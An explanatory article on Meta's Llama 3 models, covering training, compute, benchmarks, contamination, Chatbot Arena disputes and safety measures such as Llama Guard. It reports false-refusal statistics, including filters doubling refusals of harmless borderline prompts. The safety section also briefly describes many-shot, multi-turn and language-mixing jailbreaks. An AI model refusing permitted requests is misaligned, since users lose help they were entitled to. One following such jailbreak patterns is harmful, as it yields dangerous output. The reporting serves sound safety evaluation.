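# Llama 3: Meta's open-weight models of 2024 and their distance from closed models

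## What Meta released in 2024 and how the models were made

Llama 3 is a family of large language models that Meta released in four stages between April and December 2024. A language model writes by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The Llama 3 models have between about 1 billion (1B) and 405 billion (405B) parameters, which anyone who accepted Meta's licence could download. OpenAI and Anthropic did not release the parameters of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading models of that summer, and much of the interest in Llama 3 came from how little it seemed to lag behind them.

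An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (weights) people can download, run on their own machines and modify. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and outsiders can use it only through a product or a paid interface. Meta calls Llama open source, but the usual definitions of that term require more than weights. The European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 3.3* entry lists the training data as undisclosed and the licence as one not recognised by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, more accurately uses the narrower label "open weights" on its *Llama 3.3 70B* page.

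Meta released the first Llama in February 2023 and Llama 2 that July. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later described Llama 2 as "only comparable to an older generation of models behind the frontier" in a post quoted in Digital Trends' *Meta unveils Llama 3.1, its biggest and best open source model yet*.

| Release | Date in 2024 | Sizes | Context length | Languages | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
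| Llama 3 | 18 April | 8B, 70B | 8,192 tokens | English | Text |
| Llama 3.1 | 23 July | 8B, 70B, 405B | 128K tokens | Eight | Text |
| Llama 3.2, small models | 25 September | 1B, 3B | 128K tokens | Eight | Text |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 25 September | 11B, 90B | 128K tokens | Eight for text, English only with images | Text and images |
| Llama 3.3 | 6 December | 70B | 128K tokens | Eight | Text |

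The last date comes from Meta's model card, *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*. The eight languages are English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. Context length is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. A token is about four characters, so the April models could handle about a dozen pages and the later ones a novel. Most of the models came in two versions, a pre-trained one that only continues a text and an "Instruct" one that post-training had turned into an assistant. Llama 3.3 came only as an assistant.

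Llama 3.1 is the main release to study because the others either led up to it or were developed from it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) describes in unusual detail how Meta made it. The description is Meta's own, and outsiders cannot check it by repeating the work because they lack the training data.

### The training text

Much of the text came from the web, and none of it was from later than 2023. Meta first removed whole sites that were full of personal information, ranked as harmful under its safety standards, or known to contain adult content. A custom parser then extracted the text from each remaining page. It preserved mathematics and code, and it kept the hidden descriptions attached to images because many sites display formulas as pictures and write them out only in those descriptions.

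Meta then removed duplicates. It kept only the latest copy of the page at each web address, dropped near-identical documents, and deleted lines that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. The line rule removed menus and cookie warnings, but also some good text that was common. Meta kept the rule because test models trained on the result did much better.

The remaining text still varied in quality, so Meta scored it with classifiers, small models that sort text into categories. One very fast classifier estimated whether Wikipedia would be likely to cite a page. For another, Meta wrote out its quality requirements, had Llama 2, its 2023 model, label a sample of pages against them, and trained a smaller model to imitate those labels across the whole collection using less compute. Similar classifiers picked out pages with worked mathematics or code.

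Meta also adjusted how much of each kind of text to use. It cut back subjects that are overrepresented on the web, such as arts and entertainment, then trained several small models on each candidate mix and used their results to predict how a large model would perform. The final mix was roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. Meta changed these proportions somewhat during training, adding mathematics and non-English text and reducing sources that proved to be low quality.

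Meta trained the flagship model on 15.6 trillion tokens, compared with 1.8 trillion for Llama 2. Code made up 17% of the total, or about 2.7 trillion tokens, which is more than Llama 2's entire training set.

### Size and compute

Meta kept the network's design conservative. Llama 3.1 is a Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, and it is dense, which means it uses every parameter to process every token. Many developers prefer a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of the parameters for each token, but Meta chose a dense model because it wanted training to be stable. It credits its gains over Llama 2 mainly to better data and larger scale. One of the few design changes was a bigger vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, which raised the average English token from 3.17 characters to 3.94, so the same number of tokens covers about a quarter more text.

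As a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations. Processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working backwards from the error to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* catalogue page gives each model's training time in GPU-hours, the total hours across all the H100s, the Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs) on which Meta trained.

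| Model | Calculation | Operations | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405B | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 30.84 million |
| 70B | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.0 million |
| 8B | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.46 million |

The figure for the 405B model matches the one Meta published. GPU hours fall more slowly than operations as the models get smaller, so the formula is only a rough guide to GPU time. For the largest Llama 2 model, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.8 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 7.6 × 10²³ operations. The 8B model of 2024 therefore took about as much arithmetic to train as the largest Llama model of 2023.

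Meta chose the size of its 405-billion-parameter model by extrapolating from much smaller ones. With a fixed budget of operations, a developer can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot, and some combination in between gives the lowest prediction error. To find it, Meta trained models of between 40 million and 16 billion parameters on budgets of up to 10²² operations. The best number of tokens grew as the budget raised to the power 0.53, so a budget a hundred times larger calls for about eleven or twelve times as much text and eight or nine times as many parameters. Extended to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four thousand times the largest experimental budget, the trend gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. The error changes little near the optimum, so Meta did not need to match it exactly.

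Meta deliberately trained the 8B model on far more text than the compute-optimal amount, which *Introducing Meta Llama 3* (Meta, 2024) put at about 200 billion tokens for a model of that size. Meta used some 15 trillion, or 75 times as many. A larger model could have reached the same quality with less training compute, but running a model that millions of people download takes far more compute than training it. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 16 billion for the 8B model and 810 billion for the 405B. The extra training is done once, while the smaller model saves compute on every token it produces. Meta found that the 8B model kept improving well past its optimum, though on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of the text brings a similar gain and so each further trillion tokens brings less.

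### The training run

Meta trained the 405B model on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs at once. At the reported 400 trillion operations a second per GPU, the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations used in training would take 67 days without interruption. The logged 30.84 million GPU hours come to 78 days on the same number of GPUs. Interruptions account for part of the difference.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions over 54 days of the training run. Of these, 47 were planned, for work such as firmware upgrades, and 419 were unplanned, or about one every three hours. Meta traced about 78% of the unplanned interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. It attributes 58.7% to GPUs, but the counts in the paper's table add up to 268 of 419, or 64%.

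Individual GPUs rarely failed. If all 16,384 were running throughout, 268 failures in 54 days amount to one per GPU every nine years. But the GPUs work in lockstep, each waiting for the others' results, so a single failure can force the whole job to restart from its last saved state. Meta automated diagnosis and restarts so thoroughly that staff needed to intervene significantly only three times, and more than 90% of the elapsed time went to useful training. Throughput also varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day, because the GPUs slowed in the midday heat. When thousands of them paused or resumed together, the data centre's power draw changed suddenly by tens of megawatts.

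For most of the run, Meta trained the model on sequences of at most 8,192 tokens. The computation for attention, the part of a Transformer that relates each token to the ones before it, grows with the square of the sequence length, so a text 16 times as long takes 256 times as much. Meta therefore left long texts to the end, when it lengthened the sequences from 8K to 128K tokens in six steps, using about 800 billion tokens in all. It moved on from each length only when the model's scores on short texts had fully recovered and the model could find a single planted fact anywhere in a text of that length.

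Pre-training ended with a short phase in which Meta lowered the learning rate (the size of each correction to the parameters) to zero while feeding in more of its best data. In an experiment, adding practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks to this phase raised the 8B model's result by 24% on GSM8K and by 6.4% on MATH, but had a negligible effect on the 405B model. Meta reports that it kept the training sets of common benchmarks out of this phase for the released models.

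### Six rounds of post-training

A pre-trained model continues text, so it may respond to a question with another question. Post-training trains it to answer instead. Meta did this in six rounds, using the same four methods in each.

The first step was *reward modelling*. Annotators put prompts to two versions of the model, marked which answer was better and by how much, and sometimes edited the better answer to improve it further. Meta then trained a separate model on these comparisons to give any answer a score estimating how much the annotators would like it. About 82% of the comparisons concerned general requests in English and 7% concerned code.

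*Rejection sampling* uses those scores to produce good examples. For each prompt, the best current model generates 10 to 30 answers, and Meta keeps the highest-scoring one.

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model on the answers that were kept, together with other examples. The model learns to predict the next token, as in pre-training, but only errors in the answer count, not those in the prompt.

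*Direct preference optimization* reuses the pairs of better and worse answers, adjusting the parameters so that the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one. It measures both changes against a copy of the model from before this step, which discourages the model from drifting far from what it already does well. The April models had also gone through proximal policy optimization, an older technique in which the model generates answers during training and the reward model scores them. For the July models, Meta found that direct preference optimization needed less computing power at large sizes and gave better results, especially at following instructions.

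Each new round used fresh comparisons and answers from the latest models. Meta did its safety training in the same rounds.

In *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024), Meta states that it generated the vast majority of its supervised fine-tuning examples synthetically, rather than having people write them. The 8B and 70B models improved markedly when trained on the output of a larger model. Meta had no larger model to generate examples for the 405B, and training it on its own output did not help and sometimes made it worse.

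For programming, Meta worked around this problem by using software to check the model's answers. The model wrote a solution and a set of tests for it. Software checked the syntax and ran the tests, and any errors went back to the model for another attempt. Only exchanges that passed every check entered the training data. About a fifth of the solutions were wrong at first and right after correction. This procedure produced about a million of the more than 2.7 million synthetic examples for code. It suits tasks that software can check, but most requests to an assistant can't be checked this way.

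### What it takes to run the models

At the usual precision, each parameter takes up two bytes. The weights of the 8B model therefore need 16 GB of memory, which a good gaming graphics card has. The 70B model's weights need 140 GB, which two 80 GB H100s can hold with little to spare. The 405B model's weights need 810 GB, which is 170 GB more than a standard server with eight H100s has, and processing text takes additional memory. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes splitting the model across sixteen GPUs in two servers.

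The text being processed also takes up memory. For every token in its context, a model stores intermediate results in each layer to avoid recomputing them. Based on the published dimensions (126 layers, each with 8 sets of stored results made up of two lists of 128 numbers), the 405B model needs about half a megabyte per token, or 68 GB for a full context of 128K tokens. If each of the model's 128 attention heads kept its own set, it would need sixteen times as much. Instead, groups of heads share a set, a technique known as grouped-query attention, which helps make the long context practical.

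Meta also published a version of the 405B model that fits in the memory of a single server. It stores most of the parameters in the feed-forward layers, which make up the bulk of the network, in one byte each instead of two. Such coarse rounding can do damage that benchmarks miss. Early versions occasionally produced garbled answers while their benchmark scores stayed high, so Meta judged the final version by comparing reward-model scores on 100,000 answers and found almost no difference.

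Even so, most of the developers who were free to download the model lacked the resources for a machine with eight H100s. Meta acknowledged this in September, when it presented its next release as one for people without them.

### Small models, vision and Llama 3.3

Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) announcement describes how the company made the 1B and 3B models from larger ones. Engineers first pruned the 8B model of Llama 3.1, removing whole parts of the network in one step and rescaling what was left. They then repaired the damage from pruning with distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In ordinary pre-training, a model learns only from the token that actually comes next in the text. The 1B and 3B models were also trained to match the probabilities that the 8B and 70B models gave to every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than a single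 right answer because they also show which other continuations would have been reasonable.

According to Meta's model card, *Llama 3.2 1b*, the small models were trained on up to 9 trillion tokens and took about 920,000 GPU hours in total, including the time the larger models spent producing probabilities. That is less than the 8B model alone needed. The 1B model takes up about 2.4 GB on a phone. A compressed version, with most parameters reduced to four bits each, takes up 1.1 GB and generated 50 tokens a second on a OnePlus 12, compared with 19 for the original.

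Meta built the vision models by adding an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers, to its 8B and 70B text models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* described an experimental version in July, in which the encoder cuts an image into 256 patches and produces one list for each. New cross-attention layers, one after every fourth layer of the language model, pass information from the patches to the text tokens, much as the existing layers pass it between tokens. These additions bring the 8B model to 11B parameters and the 70B model to 90B.

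Meta left the language model's parameters unchanged while it trained these layers on 6 billion pairs of images and captions. Developers could therefore replace a text-only model with its vision counterpart without losing performance on text, and Meta's *Llama 3.2 11B Vision* card lists the same text scores as for Llama 3.1. The method also took little compute, about 2 million GPU hours for both sizes. However, the models are limited to English when answering questions about images.

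Llama 3.3 kept the size and architecture of the 70B model. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, credited the improvement to new post-training techniques "including online preference optimization", in a post reproduced in heise online's *Llama 3.3* report. "Online" generally means that the model produces new answers for comparison during training, whereas the earlier method used pairs collected beforehand. Meta's model card lists the 70B model of Llama 3.1 as the base and gives a training time of 7.0 million GPU hours, the same as for that model, so Meta almost certainly kept the July pre-training and redid only the later stages. The card gives few details about the new post-training beyond its use of more than 25 million synthetic examples.

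In *The future of AI*, its review of the year published on 19 December 2024, Meta described the smaller model as similar in performance to the 405B model at a fraction of the serving cost. The smaller model is cheaper to serve because it needs 140 GB of memory instead of 810 GB and about a sixth of the arithmetic for each token.

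## How close Llama 3 came to the closed models

People who said in 2024 that Llama 3 had closed the gap could mean that it matched the closed models on standard tests, that users liked its answers as much, or that Meta had caught up quickly. The 405B model scored within three points of GPT-4o on the best-known tests and ranked fifth in users' votes. It arrived either ten weeks or sixteen months later than its closed counterpart, depending on which model is used for the comparison.

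### Points on benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, and the score is usually the percentage a model gets right. MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law. MMLU-Pro is a harder version with ten options per question instead of four. GPQA has biology, physics and chemistry questions that specialists wrote to be hard even for clever non-specialists with web access. MATH contains problems from school competitions. In HumanEval, the model writes 164 short Python functions from descriptions, and software tests the code.

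*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives these scores for the July models and their rivals. Where Meta had both its own score for a rival and a published one, it used the higher.

| Benchmark | 8B | 70B | 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.0 | 86.0 | 88.6 | 88.7 | 88.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.3 | 66.4 | 73.3 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| GPQA | 32.8 | 46.7 | 51.1 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| MATH | 51.9 | 68.0 | 73.8 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
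| HumanEval | 72.6 | 80.5 | 89.0 | 90.2 | 92.0 |

Several of these differences are too small to mean much. On HumanEval, Claude's three-point lead over the 405B model amounts to five functions, and Meta gives a margin of error of 4.8 points for the 405B's score. The same formula gives a margin of about 4.6 points on GPQA's main set of 448 questions. GPT-4o's lead there could be due to chance, but Claude's lead of 8.3 points probably isn't.

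Scores also depend on how the models are prompted. The MMLU scores in the table were measured with each model reasoning before it answered. When the models saw five worked examples and answered directly, the 405B scored 87.3, GPT-4o 89.1 and Claude 89.9. In tool use, where a model has to call other software correctly, the 405B beat Claude by 13 points on the Nexus benchmark and lost to it by 25 on API-Bench.

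Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* page covers a wider range of tests and shows how much the best models have improved since. GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5 are harder subsets of the tests above. SimpleBench uses everyday reasoning puzzles with a catch, WeirdML uses unusual machine-learning tasks, and Cybench uses problems from hacking competitions.

| Benchmark | 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best score, December 2026 |
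|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85% | 84% | 87% | 88% |
| GPQA Diamond | 51% | 49% | 54% | 97% |
| MATH Level 5 | 50% | 51% | 52% | 98% |
| SimpleBench | 23% | – | 28% | 95% |
| WeirdML | 21% | – | 31% | 94% |
| Cybench | 8% | – | 18% | 93% |

The 2024 models scored nearly the same on the first three rows. The last two rows require a model to work through an unfamiliar problem in code, and Claude scored about one and a half times as high as the 405B on one and more than twice as high on the other. Llama 3 had caught up more on exam questions than on this kind of work. MMLU was also poorly suited to showing a gap, since the 405B was already within three points of the highest score that Epoch AI lists today.

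Meta also had annotators compare pairs of responses to about 7,000 prompts that the teams developing the model had not seen. Of these prompts, 60% were hard. A response won only if the annotator called it "better" or "much better", and Meta left ties out of the win rates. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the 405B did better on English prompts and worse on coding and reasoning. It was level with GPT-4o on English prompts and had mixed results on other prompts. Meta observed that tone, structure and length heavily influenced these judgements, so they measure something other than correctness.

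Llama 3.3 achieved much of the 405B's performance at about a sixth of the size. In Meta's model card, it scores 77.0 on MATH, above the 405B's 73.8, and 88.4 on HumanEval, just below the 405B's 89.0. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as a minimum word count, it scores 92.1, compared with 88.6 for the 405B. But its MMLU score is 86.0, the same as the July 70B model's. That fits with Meta having redone only the post-training, which can improve how a model works through a problem but adds few facts.

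### Test questions in the training text

A benchmark score is weaker evidence of a model's ability if the training data included the questions. Benchmark questions circulate on the web, and much of the text Meta used for training came from there.

Meta looked for runs of eight tokens that appeared both in a test question and in its pre-training text. It counted a question as contaminated if such runs made up a large enough share of it, then compared the score on the whole test with the score on the clean questions alone. For the 405B model, the estimated gain from contamination was 14.3 points on HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, 1.3 points on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and zero on MATH. The method flagged so many questions in MMLU, MMLU-Pro and HumanEval that Meta could not make a usable estimate for them, and Meta did not report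 results for GPQA. MATH is therefore the only one of the five tests in the first table for which Meta's estimate showed no gain from contamination. Meta removed exact copies of test prompts from its post-training data, but this would leave reworded copies in place.

Outsiders cannot search the training text, but they can check whether a model does better on a famous test than on a similar new one. For *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write new questions in the style of existing benchmarks. They ran 20 models on both versions and used the results to predict a model's score on the original from its score on the new questions. The pre-trained Llama 3 70B, released in April, scored 69.0% on ARC, a set of science questions, which was 7.6 points more than predicted. Its score on HellaSwag was 3.1 points more than predicted. The model did not do significantly worse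 when the researchers reworded the original questions, so it had not simply memorised their text. The evidence of inflated scores on MMLU and GSM8K was too weak to count as a finding. The method can only detect inflation beyond what is usual, because the other models used to make the prediction may have seen the tests too.

Benchmarks understate the gap if Llama's scores were more inflated than those of its closed rivals. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned 1,205 new problems to match GSM8K. GPT, Claude and Gemini models did about as well on the new problems as on the old, while some models in the Llama family did worse on the new ones. The strongest models, open or closed, generally showed little or no drop. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), using a conservative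 rule, classed 13.8% of MMLU questions as contaminated, a problem for open and closed models alike.

If familiar questions gave the 405B model an extra two or three points, that advantage would be as large as most of the differences between its scores and GPT-4o's, so the benchmarks can't show which model was better. None of this suggests that the 405B model's results were meaningless.

### Users' votes

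Chatbot Arena avoids part of this problem because its users write their own prompts. As *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes, a visitor enters a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better answer. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

The site turns these votes into ratings. Simply counting wins would favour models that had met weak opponents, so it uses the Bradley–Terry model, which finds the set of ratings that best explains all the votes together. Arena explains that the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a match:

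P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

The 70B model of Llama 3.1 entered the list with a rating of 1244, 38 points above its April predecessor's 1206. With that lead, the newer model should win about 55% of their matches (1/(1 + 10^(−38/400)) ≈ 0.55), so a user who tried both on a handful of prompts would hardly notice the difference.

Llama 3 achieved its best Arena result within three weeks of its release, when the April 70B model reached the top of the English-language ranking after more than 50,000 battles. Shortly before the release, the highest-ranked open model was Cohere's Command R+, in sixth place, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Command R+ now ranked 6th on the LMSYS Chatbot Arena*. The 70B model was competing with GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat it on many benchmarks.

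LMSYS, which ran Chatbot Arena, looked into the reasons for Llama 3's results on the site in *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024). Llama 3 70B won between 47.7% and 51.3% of its matches against five leading models. It did best at brainstorming and writing, and worst at mathematics and translation. LMSYS had GPT-4 Turbo check each prompt against seven criteria of difficulty, such as whether it required specialist knowledge or several steps of reasoning. Llama 3's win rate fell from about 50% to about 40% as prompts met more of the criteria. It reached about 60% on open-ended creative requests.

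Llama 3's answers were also friendlier and more conversational than its rivals', and more often contained exclamation marks. These traits were slightly more common in the matches it won, but LMSYS did not conclude that they caused the wins. It ruled out two simpler explanations, because removing duplicate prompts or giving every voter equal weight barely changed the results. Most likely, the model earned its rank on the kind of prompts people mostly entered, and would have placed lower in a ranking limited to hard problems.

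When the July models joined the ranking, the 405B came fifth overall, ahead of GPT-4 Turbo but behind GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's best Gemini model. The 70B was ninth. In August 2024 the site's operators introduced a correction for style, adding answer length and the use of headings, lists and bold type to the statistical model. The 405B rose in the corrected ranking and came third on hard prompts, so presentation does not explain its place. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* page lists the corrected ranking as the default in late 2026, with Gemini 4 Carbon leading at 1528. The operators have recalculated the ratings many times since 2024, so one cannot use the formula to compare that rating with the old 1244.

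### The dispute over the Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million Arena battles and found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Every rating contains some luck, so the highest of many tends to overstate the model's quality. In the paper's most striking example, Meta tested 27 private variants in one month.

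Those variants preceded Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025. In the best-known incident, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" in the Arena, which was not the model people could download. The Arena wrote, in a statement quoted by Willison, that Meta should have made clear that it had customised this version to please voters. The Arena then added the public version and changed its rules. Neither the variants nor this incident shows that Meta did the same with Llama 3.

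Other parts of the criticism cover the Llama 3 period, since the data run from January 2024 to April 2025. Developers of closed models received an estimated 61.4% of the Arena's data, which they could use to train models to do better there. In one experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. The site had also quietly retired 205 of 243 public models, most of them open. Retirements can make ratings less reliable because the remaining models no longer meet the same opponents. Llama was a poor example of a neglected open model, however, since Singh and colleagues list Meta with OpenAI, Google and xAI among the developers whose models the site showed most often. Several of the researchers disclose that they worked at Cohere, which had entered its own models.

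The Arena's operators replied that they had announced their policy on private testing in 2024 and that a company that chose to test more variants was not treating others unfairly. They also argued that any inflation from a lucky early score wears off as new votes come in after release. This answers part of the objection about selection, but not the objection about training on the data, which gives an advantage that persists however many people vote.

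### Months of delay

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. At its release, the 405B model ranked second of the 67 models Epoch AI tracked. As of December 2026, it ranks 169th of 248, with a score of 128 compared with 173 for the best model.

The score of 128 is the same as that of GPT-4o, which had come out only ten weeks earlier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a month older than the 405B, scores 130. By this measure Llama 3 had almost caught up. But Epoch AI also studied the question in 2024, and its lead researcher, Ben Cottier, told TIME that the best open models were about a year behind. One example was the 405B, which had taken 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4.

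Both figures can be right because closed models had improved so little in between. Epoch AI gives the GPT-4 of March 2023 a score of 126, with a wide margin of error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months later, scored about four points higher. When scores rise this slowly, a two-point difference can mean a few weeks or more than a year. Llama 3 caught up during this period of slow progress. The best score has since risen 43 points in about two and a half years, and at that rate a model trailing by two points would be only weeks behind.

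Epoch AI's later estimates are shorter than a year. In October 2025 it put the average lag at three months, or about seven points. From January to May 2026 the lag was four months, or eight points. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page also lists results for narrower skills. In October 2026 the best open model was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, and in September open models were about seven months behind at understanding IKEA furniture assembly.

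Such averages depend on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost half. Some of the difference may be an artefact, because private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose faults can lower the scores. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to any single number because it hides which abilities open models lag in.

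An open model can also be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable than the best of them. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a closed model first reached an open model's score on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months before GLM-5.2's release. By then the best closed model had scored 60.

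### Meta's models since Llama 3

After Llama 4, Meta released no open-weight model for more than a year. Its next flagship, Muse Spark, appeared on 8 April 2026 and was closed. It scored 155 on Epoch AI's index, within a few points of that month's best models and above every open model.

Meta returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a personal computer. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reports that Meta trained it on data generated by the closed Muse Spark models. In Meta's own tests, Muse Glimmer beat two open models of similar size, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B, on half of about two dozen benchmarks.

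The larger Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. According to Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, it has 816 billion parameters but uses 42 billion for each token, and Meta called it the most capable American open-weight model to date. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, agreed with Meta but placed the model behind two Chinese ones, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which had already been out for two and three months. Excluding Muse Spark Open and Beam, a new model from the American company Reflection, he counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models ahead of the best Western one.

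The Chinese models have improved at practical work as well as on benchmarks. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

In 2024 Meta released the weights of its best model, the 405B. A few days before releasing Muse Spark Open, Meta introduced Muse Wonder but kept it closed. Lambert ranked Muse Wonder behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks.

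## Safeguards inside and outside the model

The developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it, suspend accounts and change the model at any time. Meta had none of these controls over the copies of Llama 3 that people downloaded, so it relied on two kinds of safeguard. Safety training taught the models to refuse certain requests, and every download includes this tendency because it is part of the parameters. Separate filters check a model's input and output, but only if the person running the model also runs them.

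### Teaching the models when to refuse

Meta judged its safety training by the violation rate, which is how often a model's answer breaks the safety policy, and the false refusal rate, which is how often the model refuses a harmless request. A model that refuses everything never breaks the policy but is useless, so Meta had to lower the violation rate without letting false refusals climb. For each language or capability, it assembled more than 4,000 test prompts. Some were adversarial prompts, designed to obtain a harmful answer, and others were borderline prompts, which sounded suspicious but should get a helpful answer, such as a question about how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend.

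Meta also put both kinds of prompt into the post-training data. A model trained only on adversarial examples may learn to refuse any request containing a word like "steal". Borderline examples with similar wording train it to respond to the intent of the request. Meta used a higher proportion of borderline examples in the risk areas it found hardest. It also found that the quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Human annotators made mistakes on the subtler policies, so Meta built AI tools to help check their work.

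The 8B model needed a larger share of safety examples than the 70B to become comparably safe. Smaller models were worse at telling adversarial prompts from borderline ones, so training them to refuse more harmful requests also made them refuse more harmless ones. Meta therefore used a different mix of data for each size.

Safety training in English did not carry over well to other languages, so Meta had to collect examples for each. An attacker can also fill the long context window with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and the model may continue the pattern. Meta trained the models on examples of resisting this, and reports that the training largely neutralised attacks with as many as 256 such exchanges.

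*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that, without external safeguards, the 405B model broke the safety policy much less often than a competing open model but refused more harmless requests. These results are hard to assess because Meta wrote the prompts, withheld the competitors' names and acknowledged that outsiders could not reproduce the figures. Meta's testers still got harmful answers from the models, especially over several turns of conversation or by mixing languages.

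### Llama Guard

Llama Guard is a language model that Meta trained to classify text instead of answering it. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first version, which was built from the 7B model of Llama 2. The model reads a conversation and a list of prohibited categories, labels the conversation safe or unsafe, and names the category if it is unsafe. An application can check both the user's prompt before the main model receives it and the main model's answer before the user sees it. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* documentation for Llama Guard 2 gives a separate template for each check, and developers can put their own categories in these templates.

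Meta built Llama Guard 2 on the 8B model of April 2024 and Llama Guard 3 on the 8B model of July. The third version covers Llama 3.1's eight languages and 13 hazards from a list by MLCommons, an industry consortium:

- violent crimes, non-violent crimes and sex-related crimes
- child sexual exploitation and sexual content
- suicide and self-harm
- indiscriminate weapons
- hate and defamation
- privacy and intellectual property
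- elections
- specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice

Meta added a fourteenth category for attempts to abuse a code interpreter, the tool that lets a model run the programs it writes.

Two more versions followed in the autumn. Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, adapted the 11B vision model to judge prompts that combine text and images. Meta also made a 1B version for phones, which Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, compressed to 440 MB, about a seventh of its original size. They found that the compressed model classified text at least as well as the uncompressed one. On an ordinary Android phone, it began its reply within 2.5 seconds.

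Meta tested the 8B filter on the 405B model's conversations. In English, checking both prompts and answers cut violations by 86% and raised false refusals by 102%. Meta reported these effects as relative changes and showed the rates themselves in charts. The table below converts the changes into counts using invented starting rates, in which the unfiltered model breaks the policy on 100 of 1,000 adversarial prompts and refuses 100 of 1,000 borderline ones.

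| Filter | Violations per 1,000 adversarial prompts (invented base) | False refusals per 1,000 borderline prompts (invented base) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Prompts only | 24 | 195 |
| Answers only | 25 | 125 |
| Both | 14 | 202 |

Checking answers alone provides most of the benefit, preventing 75 violations in this example while causing 25 more refusals. Checking prompts as well prevents another 11 violations but causes another 77 refusals. A filter that checks only the prompt can block a suspicious question that the model would have answered harmlessly. Meta also found that prompts were much harder than answers for both people and models to label.

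The doubling of false refusals applies to borderline prompts, which Meta chose because they are easy to misjudge. Most people rarely ask such questions. If one request in a hundred were borderline, which is again an invented figure, 10,000 requests would include 100 borderline ones, and false refusals among them would rise from 10 to about 20. A service for teenagers or crime novelists would receive more borderline requests, so its users would notice the filter more.

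The effect also varied by language and hazard. With both checks on, violations fell by 77% in German but only 48% in Italian. In English, the filter removed every violation Meta had recorded for elections and defamation, but only 59% of those for child sexual exploitation and 62% for suicide and self-harm. Developers can switch off individual categories, such as elections for a service that needs to discuss them freely.

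In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) tested the filter separately on requests for help with cyberattacks. Checking both prompts and answers roughly halved the 405B model's violations. The system wrongly refused 10% of borderline requests when it checked both and 2% when it checked only answers.

### Filters for attacks and code

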